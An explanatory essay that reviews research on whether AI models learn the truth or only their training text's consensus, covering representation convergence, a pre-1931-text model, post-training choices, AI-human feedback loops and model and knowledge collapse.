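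Lenz already has 365 claims on which five leading systems agreed in the summer, and Jordanov and colleagues are considering having people label them. If 5 percent turned out to be false, a sample of that size would put the true rate between roughly 3 and 8 percent. Unanimous claims are easier than average, so the researchers would also need each system's accuracy on all 997 claims. They could also ask one chatbot each question three times, ask three chatbots once each, and compare how often the unanimous answers are right. This would separate the benefit of using different companies' models from the benefit of asking more than once.

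## Whether AI models converge on their training text or on reality

The leading chatbots learned from much of the same text, so an answer they share might be true or might just be what most people have written. For most questions, it is both. When the true answer differs from the common one, a model tends to give whichever its training rewarded, and different stages of training reward different things.

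### Why predicting text often produces true answers

In the first stage of training, software scores a model on the probability, p, that it gave to each word that actually came next. The penalty is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a word that the model gave a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for a word that it gave 1/8.

Suppose that 90 percent of the passages in an archive that deal with some question give answer A, and 10 percent give answer B. If a model gives A a probability of q and B the rest, its average penalty is:

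**−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q)**

The penalty is lowest, at 0.47 bits, when q is 0.9, the share of passages that give A. It rises to 0.68 bits if the model is 99 percent sure of A, and to almost 6 bits if it is 99 percent sure of B. None of these figures depends on which answer is true, so this kind of training heavily penalizes a model for being sure of B even if B is true.

Predicting text still tends to produce true answers, because most writers describe the same world and true descriptions are consistent with each other. For example, 100 towns on a flat plain have 4,950 distances between pairs, but 197 numbers are enough to determine them all. That is two coordinates for each town, minus three because moving or rotating the whole map doesn't change the distances. A model that learns the map can predict every correct distance, including those nobody wrote down. Careless mistakes have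 no such pattern, so training favours learning the map over memorising each mistake separately, which would use capacity that could help the model predict something else.

This works only if the mistakes are unrelated. If every surveyor used the same faulty measuring chain, all the distances would be wrong by the same proportion and would still fit together. The model would learn a map with the wrong scale, and more text from the same surveyors would not correct it.

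To predict its training text well, a model also has to continue an astronomy textbook differently from a post by someone who thinks the Earth is flat. It can therefore learn the true account and still produce the false one when the preceding text makes it more likely.

### What the archive gets wrong or leaves out

Errors copied from a single source have misled whole professions. For more than a century, engineers calculated the lift on a wing using a figure for air pressure named after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The figure was about 50 percent too high, and books gave the same number because their authors had copied it. The Wright brothers noticed that their gliders produced much less lift than they had calculated. They worked out a lower figure from their own flights and then built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes.

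Experts can also draw the wrong conclusion before anyone has run the right test. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep children at high risk of allergies away from peanuts until age three. A British trial of 640 babies, published in 2015, found that those who ate peanuts regularly were about 80 percent less likely to be allergic to them at age five. AI models trained on the same text in 2005 would probably all have repeated the academy's advice.

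In other cases, the training data lacks an accurate record. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi recall that provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated the size of harvests. The central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A model trained on the official statistics would have reported plentiful food. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that authoritarian states suppress the open protest that would give them data for predicting unrest.

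One would expect these failures on the view that Farrell and Shalizi set out earlier, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). The paper argues that a language model is best understood as a way of using information that other people have accumulated, like a library or a market. A model summarises what people have written, much as a price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly learning from thousands of earlier applicants.

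Any such summary loses detail. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that a model may give no sign when it moves from common situations to rare or new ones. Gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore a bigger problem for users than gaps in a library's collection, because a librarian who cannot find a book usually says so.

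Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, make the stronger claim that nothing would lead a model that predicts from existing data to look beyond them. They argue that people, by contrast, can hold a belief that goes beyond the data, form a theory about how it could be true, and run experiments to produce the missing data. Their example is powered flight. They ask what a model trained before aeroplanes existed would have predicted about the chances of building one, when most of the evidence was discouraging and many eminent scientists were sceptical.

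A model trained on what was written before the Wrights flew in 1903 might well have given a mixed answer about human flight, because that text also included plenty of writing about birds and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal's accounts of his many glider flights. And many people have held beliefs that went beyond the data and turned out to be wrong, including everyone who has tried to build a perpetual motion machine. The Wrights' conviction was valuable because they tested it. The objection therefore applies mainly to a model that can only read, and has less force against one that can propose an experiment and learn from the result.

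### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Other researchers think that models trained on enough data will come to represent the world the data came from. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) named this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. The shadows stand for the text and images that models learn from. Huh and colleagues argue that if models trained on different kinds of data come to organise things in the same way, this is because the data reflect the same objects.

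A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*. Researchers can compare two models by checking which inputs each model gives similar representations. They can't compare the lists number by number because each model arranges its numbers differently.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten other photographs closest to the photograph in a model trained on images, and the ten other captions closest to the caption in a model trained on text. The score is the share of these neighbours that match, averaged over all the pairs. For example, if two of the ten photographs closest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten closest to its caption, that pair scores 0.2. Chance alone would give an average of about 0.01.

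Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, up to 0.16. A score of 0.16 means that the two kinds of model agreed on an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement partly hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

They also give a mathematical argument for convergence. It uses a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

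**pointwise mutual information = log₂ [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]**

If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 10 percent of scenes, they would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they appear together in 4 percent, four times as often, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain training methods, the similarity between a model's representations of two things settles at this value plus a constant. If photographs and sentences both recorded every event without loss, the value would be the same in each, and a model trained on either would learn the same similarities.

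Real records lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that no description fully captures a solar eclipse. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar result for another family of training methods. Two models' representations match, apart from a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training examples link the same states of it. The proof therefore assumes that the archive is a faithful record, which Farrell and colleagues doubt.

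### What later tests found

In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) deleted letters from captions and replaced parts of images with noise. The less information the captions and images shared, the lower the highest agreement score any pair of models reached. When most of the information useful for a task was in only one kind of data, models that agreed more were no longer reliably better at the task.

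A second problem is that large models can get higher similarity scores just because they are large. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, and measuring how much similarity remained. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues therefore picked the best match from the shuffled data too. After these corrections, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still tended to agree on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

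In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that even the agreement on neighbours was due to the small collection. If it contains only three cars, both models will place those three together. With millions of entries, an image model might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while a text model might match it with others of the same make. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Image models still agreed well with each other in large collections, as did text models. When they instead counted the nearest 1 percent of entries as neighbours, agreement between text and image models stayed stable as the collection grew, so the two share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

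They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with greater similarity to image models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that the captions partly explained this. With detailed captions written by people, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge were again more similar to an image model, with a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for short captions generated by software. Scores on a mathematics test were not significantly correlated with similarity, perhaps because photographs contain little that helps with algebra. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs at a time, so they didn't address the objection about small collections.

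| What the researchers compared | Average share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|
| Chance, with 1,024 pairs | 0.01 |
| Text and image models, Huh and colleagues | up to 0.16 |
| Text and image models, Koepke and colleagues, 1,024 pairs | 0.135 |
| Text and image models, Koepke and colleagues, 15 million pairs | 0.008 |
| Text and image models, Herbst and colleagues, better captions | above 0.3 |
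| Two models of the same kind, Herbst and colleagues | about 0.5 |

The studies used different models and collections, so small differences between the rows mean little.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) presents the most striking recent evidence for the hypothesis. The experiment took the direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a given word, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of part of an image in a second model, which handles both text and images. The second model then output the name of a different object for that part of the image. The text-only model had therefore learned something about objects that a model that processes images could use.

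This supports the hypothesis for ordinary objects. Photographs and sentences come from different processes, and a writer's mistake about dogs doesn't change what a camera records. Agreement between the two is hard to explain unless both depend on real dogs, just as the agreement among the different methods in Perrin's work is hard to explain unless atoms exist.

This convergence is much weaker evidence that models' beliefs are true. The scores compare which things models treat as similar. "Vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" are about the same subject and would have many of the same neighbours, so two models could arrange their concepts identically and still disagree about which sentence is true. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar internal structures are not enough to establish that models represent reality. Huh and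 colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements if the data are varied and complete enough. But they also expect a model's biases to "more accurately reflect the data's biases", which would not help with Smeaton's figure.

Models can also become alike because they all fail on unfamiliar data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the better models were more alike, as the hypothesis predicts. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By one measure of how the representations were arranged overall, the models agreed more on the unfamiliar structures than on the familiar ones, so greater agreement was not a sign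 of greater accuracy.

### A model whose archive stops in 1930

Researchers can test this more directly by leaving recent text out of a model's training and then asking the model about later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the date because American copyright on works up to the end of 1930 had expired.

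Talkie was tested on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. The test measured how improbable the wording was under the model, using the same kind of penalty as in training. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The training text therefore helped somewhat with the years just after it ended, which resembled the years before. But part of the rise must come from new vocabulary, since a description of a satellite launch uses words that were rare in 1930.

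Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor machine transcription of old documents may account for some of the rest. In separate tests, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people.

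Some of Talkie's knowledge of later events comes from modern introductions and wrongly dated documents that slipped through the data filter. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier and smaller version correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, but dated two of his 1933 laws to 1935. The current version has picked up details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. It would be a mistake to take these answers for foresight. The model also doesn't reliably indicate where its information ends. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that it is "basically" unaware of the limit.

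Programming is a better test of whether Talkie can go beyond its archive, because Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave models like Talkie a few example programs, then allowed them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, far fewer than their modern twins did, and the share rose slowly with model size. All the correct programs were very simple or slight changes to an example. For the best one, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This tiny edit required the model to apply the idea that subtraction undoes addition in a language absent from its training text.

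None of these tests shows whether Talkie would agree with the experts of 1930 when they were wrong. To find out, researchers could collect claims that most experts rejected in 1930 and later accepted, such as continental drift, and mix them with claims that experts rejected then and still reject. A model that only reproduced the consensus would give both groups low probabilities. If it rated the first group consistently higher, and the researchers had ruled out leaks, it would have found evidence in the old text that the experts had undervalued.

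### Could a model have discovered relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a harder version of this test. Kanchwala (2026) describes it in *'It's Soon'*, a report for The Free Press Journal, as an "Einstein Test" for human-level AI. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. In another account, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, taken down by Google, changes his line on AGI") (程, 2026), the model would start from the science of 1901 and have to work out what Einstein published in 1905 without hints.

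The 1911 version would make copying easy to detect. That year, Einstein published a prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the value his finished theory gives. A model that repeated the best available physics would give this wrong figure.

The archive of 1911 also contained evidence against the accepted theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predict. General relativity accounts for this difference. So a model might use the measurements in the archive to correct the opinions in it, without any new observations. Nobody could have done the same for peanut allergies in 2000, because the decisive measurements had not been made.

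A failure would be hard to interpret for now, because the cause might be too little text rather than a general inability of models to go beyond their training text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An archive that ended in 1911 would be smaller.

### Corrections from outside the archive

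During post-training in mathematics and programming, automatic checks can reward a correct answer that nobody has written down, so the model can learn something its training text may not contain. The model only has to find the answer occasionally. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have a more than 99 percent chance.

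In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that the next day it had a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Earlier work contained the question and many useful techniques, but no proof to copy. The result is strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's general claim that AI can't produce new knowledge. It does not settle their example of the Wright brothers, because software would have needed measurements of real air to check whether a wing design would fly.

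Experiments provide those measurements, but they are much slower than checking a proof. A proof checker can reject a thousand attempts in a morning, whereas the peanut trial had to run until its participants turned five. A model that proposes experiments can learn only as fast as someone can carry them out. New data on the unfamiliar structures would have helped the scientific models that Edamadaka and colleagues studied more than additional text would have.

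Web search gives a model weaker contact with reality, because the pages it finds are still text written by a person or another chatbot. Search can spread a fact-checker's correction within hours, but someone must first check the claim against the world.

Forecasting tests a model on events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. The same penalty that pushes a model to match how often people wrote something can push a forecaster to match how often something happens. If events of a certain kind occur 90 percent of the time, the best forecast is 90 percent, whatever most commentators expect. A forecaster who repeats a widely shared mistake loses points.

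*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares bots with professional forecasters on questions from May to August, set by the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. The bots must have learned something about how events unfold, since no text contained the outcomes. But they could read the same news as the professionals, and matching the best human forecasters does not show that they would be right where those forecasters share a mistake. The questions also covered only a few months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate predictions for 2050 would be.

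*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. One would expect this gap if much of the recent progress comes from automatic checks. A model that proves theorems has been trained with a checker that rejects every mistake, even a common one. No such checker has corrected its explanations of why a marriage failed or what caused a war, so its success in mathematics is a poor guide to how far to trust those explanations.

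### How developers choose between answers

When the training text is divided on a question, a chatbot's developer largely decides what it says. *Pitfalls of Probability*, an essay on AI as a kind of archive, lists several stages at which this can happen. People clean and label the data, people rate the answers, and the company later adds written rules and hidden instructions.

The effect can be large. One common method of post-training aims for the following balance between two answers:

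**new odds = old odds × e^(reward advantage / β)**

Here e is about 2.718, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its earlier answers. Suppose a model would give one answer 60 percent of the time and a second answer 40 percent, roughly as the archive does. If the second answer's reward is higher by three times β, its odds rise from 0.67 to 13.4, and the model will give this minority view from the archive 93 percent of the time.

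The formula works the same way whether the reward comes from a proof checker or from a rater with particular tastes. Talkie's archive was nearly a century old, but Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers during training. An earlier version of Talkie picked up the habit of writing in numbered lists, like those on modern websites, from this training.

A government can also influence the choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites evidence that Chinese models such as DeepSeek have learned in training to avoid direct answers about the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square, though they don't do so reliably. Plenty of text describes the killings, so missing records don't explain the evasion.

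Most choices are less sinister. Training text still contains years of advice to keep peanuts away from babies, so a developer who trains a model to prefer recent medical guidelines makes its answers more accurate. The choice is harder when experts disagree, as economists do about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A developer could have the chatbot present both sides, report a survey of economists, or follow an official body, and each policy is defensible. If several companies choose the same policy, their chatbots will agree because of it, and that agreement won't be evidence about the effects of the minimum wage.

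### Which questions get corrected

Reality corrects a model most strongly where wrong answers fail quickly, visibly and often. The table is ordered from the strongest correction to the weakest.

| Kind of question | Example | What can expose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that software can check | Does this proof follow from its assumptions? | A checker, within seconds |
| Events in the near future | Will inflation be above 3 percent in June? | The event itself, within months |
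| Facts that many people rely on | How long does rice take to cook? | The many people who try it, some of whom write about it |
| Scientific questions that nobody has tested well | Does eating a food early prevent an allergy to it? | An experiment, if somebody pays for one |
| Past events with few or unreliable records | How large was a harvest that officials exaggerated? | A new document or witness, which may never appear |
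| Questions of value | How heavily should a state tax inheritance? | Argument can expose a mistaken fact or a contradiction, but no measurement can settle the answer |

A single conversation can include most of these. Someone asking about immigration might want to add up last year's monthly arrivals, predict next year's total, learn how arrivals affect wages, find out how many people entered without being counted, and decide whether the country should admit more. A chatbot can answer all five in the same tone, although anyone with a calculator could check the first answer and nobody may ever be able to check the fourth.

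## What happens when AI learns from people who learned from AI

People often repeat a chatbot's answers, including ones that are hard to check, in blog posts, essays and online comments. A company may later train its next model on that text. If the original answer was wrong, the new model learns the mistake from many writers who seem independent but all got it from one source. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the result as a public record that earlier models and filters have altered before the next model learns from it.

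This loop can make people agree, but their agreement may no longer reflect the evidence they started with. That depends on how the AI weights their views, how much new evidence comes in, and whether anyone still has a reason to look for it.

### How AI can pull a consensus away from the evidence

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to a standard model of how people learn from each other. Everyone starts with one independent observation of some quantity. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Economists call this DeGroot learning. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the group eventually agrees.

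All the observations are equally reliable, so the best estimate from them is their plain average. The *learning gap* is the distance between that average and the estimate people finally agree on. It measures how badly the group used its information, unlike crowd error, which measures how far the group is from the truth.

The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that even when people learn in this simple way, the consensus of a large enough group gets as close to the truth as one likes. This holds provided that the most influential person's share of the total influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

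The AI averages the beliefs of the people in its training data, and everyone then gives its answer some weight:

**new belief = (1 − β) × average of people's beliefs + β × AI's answer**

**AI's new answer = ρ × AI's old answer + (1 − ρ) × average belief in its training data**

Here β is the weight people give the AI, and ρ is how much of its old answer the AI keeps each round.

Suppose ten people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Two guess 140 and eight guess 90, so their average is 100. Each person weighs all ten guesses equally, so without an AI they would all reach 100 after one round. Now suppose a company trains an AI on only the two high guesses, so its first answer is 140. From the second round on, people give the AI 20 percent of the weight, and the AI replaces half of its answer each round.

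| Round | Everyone's estimate | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 108 | 120 |
| 3 | 110.4 | 114 |
| 4 | 111.1 | 112.2 |
| 5 | 111.3 | 111.7 |
| Eventually | 111.4 | 111.4 |

The general solution gives the same result. When people weigh each other equally, the average of all the first guesses counts (1 − ρ)/β times as much as the AI's first answer. In this case that is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5:

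(140 + 2.5 × 100) / 3.5 ≈ 111.4

All ten people now agree on a wrong answer. The average squared individual error has still fallen, from 400 to about 131, although eight of the ten are slightly further from the truth than when they began. The cause would also be hard to find afterwards, because from the first round on, the two people in the training data hold the same view as everyone else, and an audit of the AI's current data would show nothing unusual.

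The two high guessers made 20 percent of the observations but account for 43 percent of the final estimate. If the group had a million members and the AI still started from those two, they would account for 29 percent of it. Their influence does not shrink towards zero as the group grows, so Golub and Jackson's condition fails. The consensus of a million people would be about as reliable as the average of 25 independent guesses.

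### Fast updates and segregated groups

In this example, it helps if the AI updates quickly. If it renewed 90 percent of its answer each round, people would settle at about 107. If it renewed only 10 percent, they would settle at about 127, because the first answer would stay in circulation longer.

The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues is the opposite, because it concerns a population divided into two segregated groups. There, the majority has too much influence even without an AI. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority then has two-thirds of the observations but 78 percent of the influence. An AI that closely follows current opinion learns this imbalance and passes it back to everyone.

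A developer could try to correct for the imbalance by giving the minority more weight in training, but would not know exactly how segregated people are or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of weights would do better than having no AI across a range of cases. They find that some range of weights does if the AI updates slowly enough, but that practically none do above a certain speed.

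The proof assumes strong segregation. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, it covers a range of populations in which people are more than four times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups, and the range extends beyond forty times. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these bounds to simplify the proof and say they are not strictly necessary. The test is also very strict, because a design fails if it does worse than no AI in even one case within the range. The theorem therefore shows that a fast-updating AI is hard to make safe for every such population, not that it usually makes people less accurate.

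Giving the minority extra weight can also backfire. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation. If the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects, and if they hardly mix, too little information passes between them to keep the AI's answer in check. When the majority is twice the minority's size, an AI that gives the majority more than 80 percent of the training weight always makes learning worse.

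Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose people in one town know about its hospital and people in another know about its factory. Each subject has its own local AI, which learns only from the town that knows the subject, and that town relies on that AI most. Local AIs like these always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one subject.

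Much of this advantage comes from the setup of the comparison, which assumes that the local systems learn from the right people but makes the global one use the same training weights for every subject. A real chatbot's developer could give more weight to the hospital's town on medical questions and to the factory's town on industrial ones. The result is therefore a good argument for keeping track of who knows what, but a weaker argument against large models in themselves.

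### Whether new evidence can still correct the group

Nobody in this model observes anything after the start, so the group cannot discover its mistake. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies people who keep collecting evidence. It defines *lock-in* as a state in which a belief has become dominant and persistent and the alternatives have faded.

In one mathematical model, people repeatedly measure the same quantity, each with independent errors. They tell an AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The AI combines these reports and sends back the result, and people combine that with their own measurements. But they mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it. They count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and report that confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everybody else.

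The outcome depends on this product:

**number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI**

A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it tenfold. The group eventually finds the true value if the product is 1 or less, but never does if it is more than 1, however many measurements people make. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough to push the product above 1.

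The product is the factor by which the weight of old evidence grows or shrinks each time it travels from people to the AI and back. At 0.9, the repeated evidence fades. At 1.1, the weight of the earliest measurements grows by 10 percent per trip, which multiplies it more than a hundredfold in 50 trips, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The group therefore becomes extremely confident in a conclusion based on whatever the first few measurements happened to be.

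Even tiny weights could cause lock-in for a chatbot with a billion users if the AI adds up its users' confidence instead of averaging it. If it averages, each of 100 people gets a weight of 1/100, and the product exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also leave open how far fact-checking, or abilities an AI gains from sources other than people, would counteract the loop.

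They then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority they consulted, which drew only on those people's opinions. One topic was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Opinions started out divided, with an average near the middle of the scale, but after 200 rounds almost all were near one end. The other three topics also ended near an extreme.

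Averaging alone would have left opinions in the middle, so something about how the model reads and rewrites opinions must have pushed them away from it. It is unclear whether real people would do the same. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. Most of the topics were matters of judgement, so the simulation shows opinions converging but can't show a group settling on a false belief.

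Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in the WildChat conversations with ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts typically were. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over about a year, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

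They also looked at the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that the new version had learned from more recent human text. On the main measure, variety took a downward turn at all three dates. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after the switches, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

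This is weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in more than its newer training text, so a change in users' messages could come from the new version's style or abilities. People can also ask about fewer subjects without coming to agree about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

### What gets lost when models copy models

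AI companies also train models directly on text that other models wrote. This can gradually degrade the new models, which researchers call *model collapse*. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes two ways this copying loses knowledge. A model can drop rare facts, or it can faithfully repeat facts that are no longer true.

Rare items disappear by chance. Suppose a training text of 30,000 words contains a certain word once. A model learns every word's frequency perfectly, then writes 30,000 words. There is a 37 percent chance that it never uses that word. For a word that appeared ten times, the chance is less than 0.01 percent. If the next model learns only from this output, it cannot recover the missing word.

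Le combines both kinds of loss in one formula for the share of knowledge that a long series of models retains:

**share retained = φ / [1 − (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u)]**

Here φ is the chance that fresh human text supplies a given fact, σ is the chance that copying passes it on intact, and u is the chance that it changes before the next model. If φ is 0.3, σ is 0.9 and u is 0.1, the share is:

0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.3 / 0.433 ≈ 0.69

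The models would retain about 69 percent of the facts. If copying were perfect or the world never changed, but not both, they would retain 81 percent. With no fresh text, φ is zero and they eventually lose everything. A companion formula suggests that in the 69 percent case they would give an outdated answer about 12 percent of the time, which is worse for a user than a visible gap.

Le tested the loss of rare items with simple models that learn which words tend to follow one another. The first model learned from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each of the next 12 learned from a mixture of the previous model's output and new extracts from the book. To test outdated facts, Le invented 2,000 people living in 50 cities and moved some of them before each new round of training. In each round, Le further trained the same small language model on a mixture of current text about where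 the people lived and the model's own earlier output.

| Fresh text in each round | Rare words kept | Correct cities if nobody moves | Correct cities if 40% move each round | Outdated cities if 40% move each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 36% | 9% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 65% | 28% | 21% |
| 50% | 86% | 81% | 46% | 19% |

Without fresh text, the Darwin models kept only 20 percent of the rare words. Even 10 percent fresh text stopped the decline, and a series of models that kept all the earlier text lost nothing. A developer can therefore prevent this kind of loss by keeping a good archive. But an archive won't show where someone who moved last month lives now. A model trained from scratch each round on only current text named the right city about 53 percent of the time, however often people moved. Models with 30 or 50 percent fresh text did better than this when nobody moved, because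 they retained information from earlier rounds, but that information produced wrong answers when 40 percent of people moved each round.

The largest model in these experiments had 125 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot, and real knowledge is not a list of 2,000 unrelated addresses, so the percentages will not carry over to commercial systems. The distinction between the two kinds of loss probably still applies to those systems, because it depends on sampling and on changes in the world, and only slightly on the type of model.

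### Who keeps finding things out

New training text has to come from people who have found something out themselves, and a good chatbot gives people less reason to do that. Le models where this leads, using a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it yourself takes away 0.3, leaving 0.7. Asking a chatbot takes no effort, so if it is right 90 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.9 on average. More people then ask, fewer do their own research, and the chatbot's training text gets worse. This stops when the chatbot is right 70 percent of the time, because asking is then worth the same as doing the research.

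At that point, people are no better off than before the chatbot existed. Someone must also keep doing research. If 5 percent of facts change with each new model and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12 percent of the training text has to come from people who found things out themselves.

People keep the benefit of asking a chatbot if they can easily check its answers and do their own research only when it is wrong. With the effort of a check set at 0.05, the chatbot's accuracy settles at about 93 percent. People also gain on average if research is harder for some than for others, because those who find it hardest benefit most from asking. Le derived these results mathematically and confirmed them in simulations, but has not tested them with real users.

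Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis gains both, and colleagues learn a little from it too. But the doctor makes the effort for the patient, without considering the benefit to colleagues. If an AI gives good advice about each patient, doctors make less effort and stop renewing the general knowledge that everyone shares. Something similar happens in Zollman's model once the researchers give up on a treatment.

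Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for a little more of it falls. Economists measure this response with an *elasticity*. At an elasticity of 4, people cut their effort by about a third when that reward falls by 10 percent. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that the complete loss of general knowledge is a stable trap only if the elasticity is above 4.

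When little knowledge is left, the elasticity determines whether it recovers. If the remaining stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and the remaining knowledge is eventually lost.

Above an elasticity of 4, sufficiently accurate AI advice makes collapse the only long-run outcome. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but some remains at any finite level of accuracy. In both cases, increasing accuracy eventually does more harm than good, while better ways of sharing what people learn always help. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the model's policy implication as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (systems that give tailored advice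 or act for the user), followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

That would be a drastic policy to base on an elasticity nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this one of their main objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a July appraisal of the model. They expect the elasticity to vary a great deal. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may keep learning even when a machine answers well. People who only want to fix a fault in their own software have less reason to.

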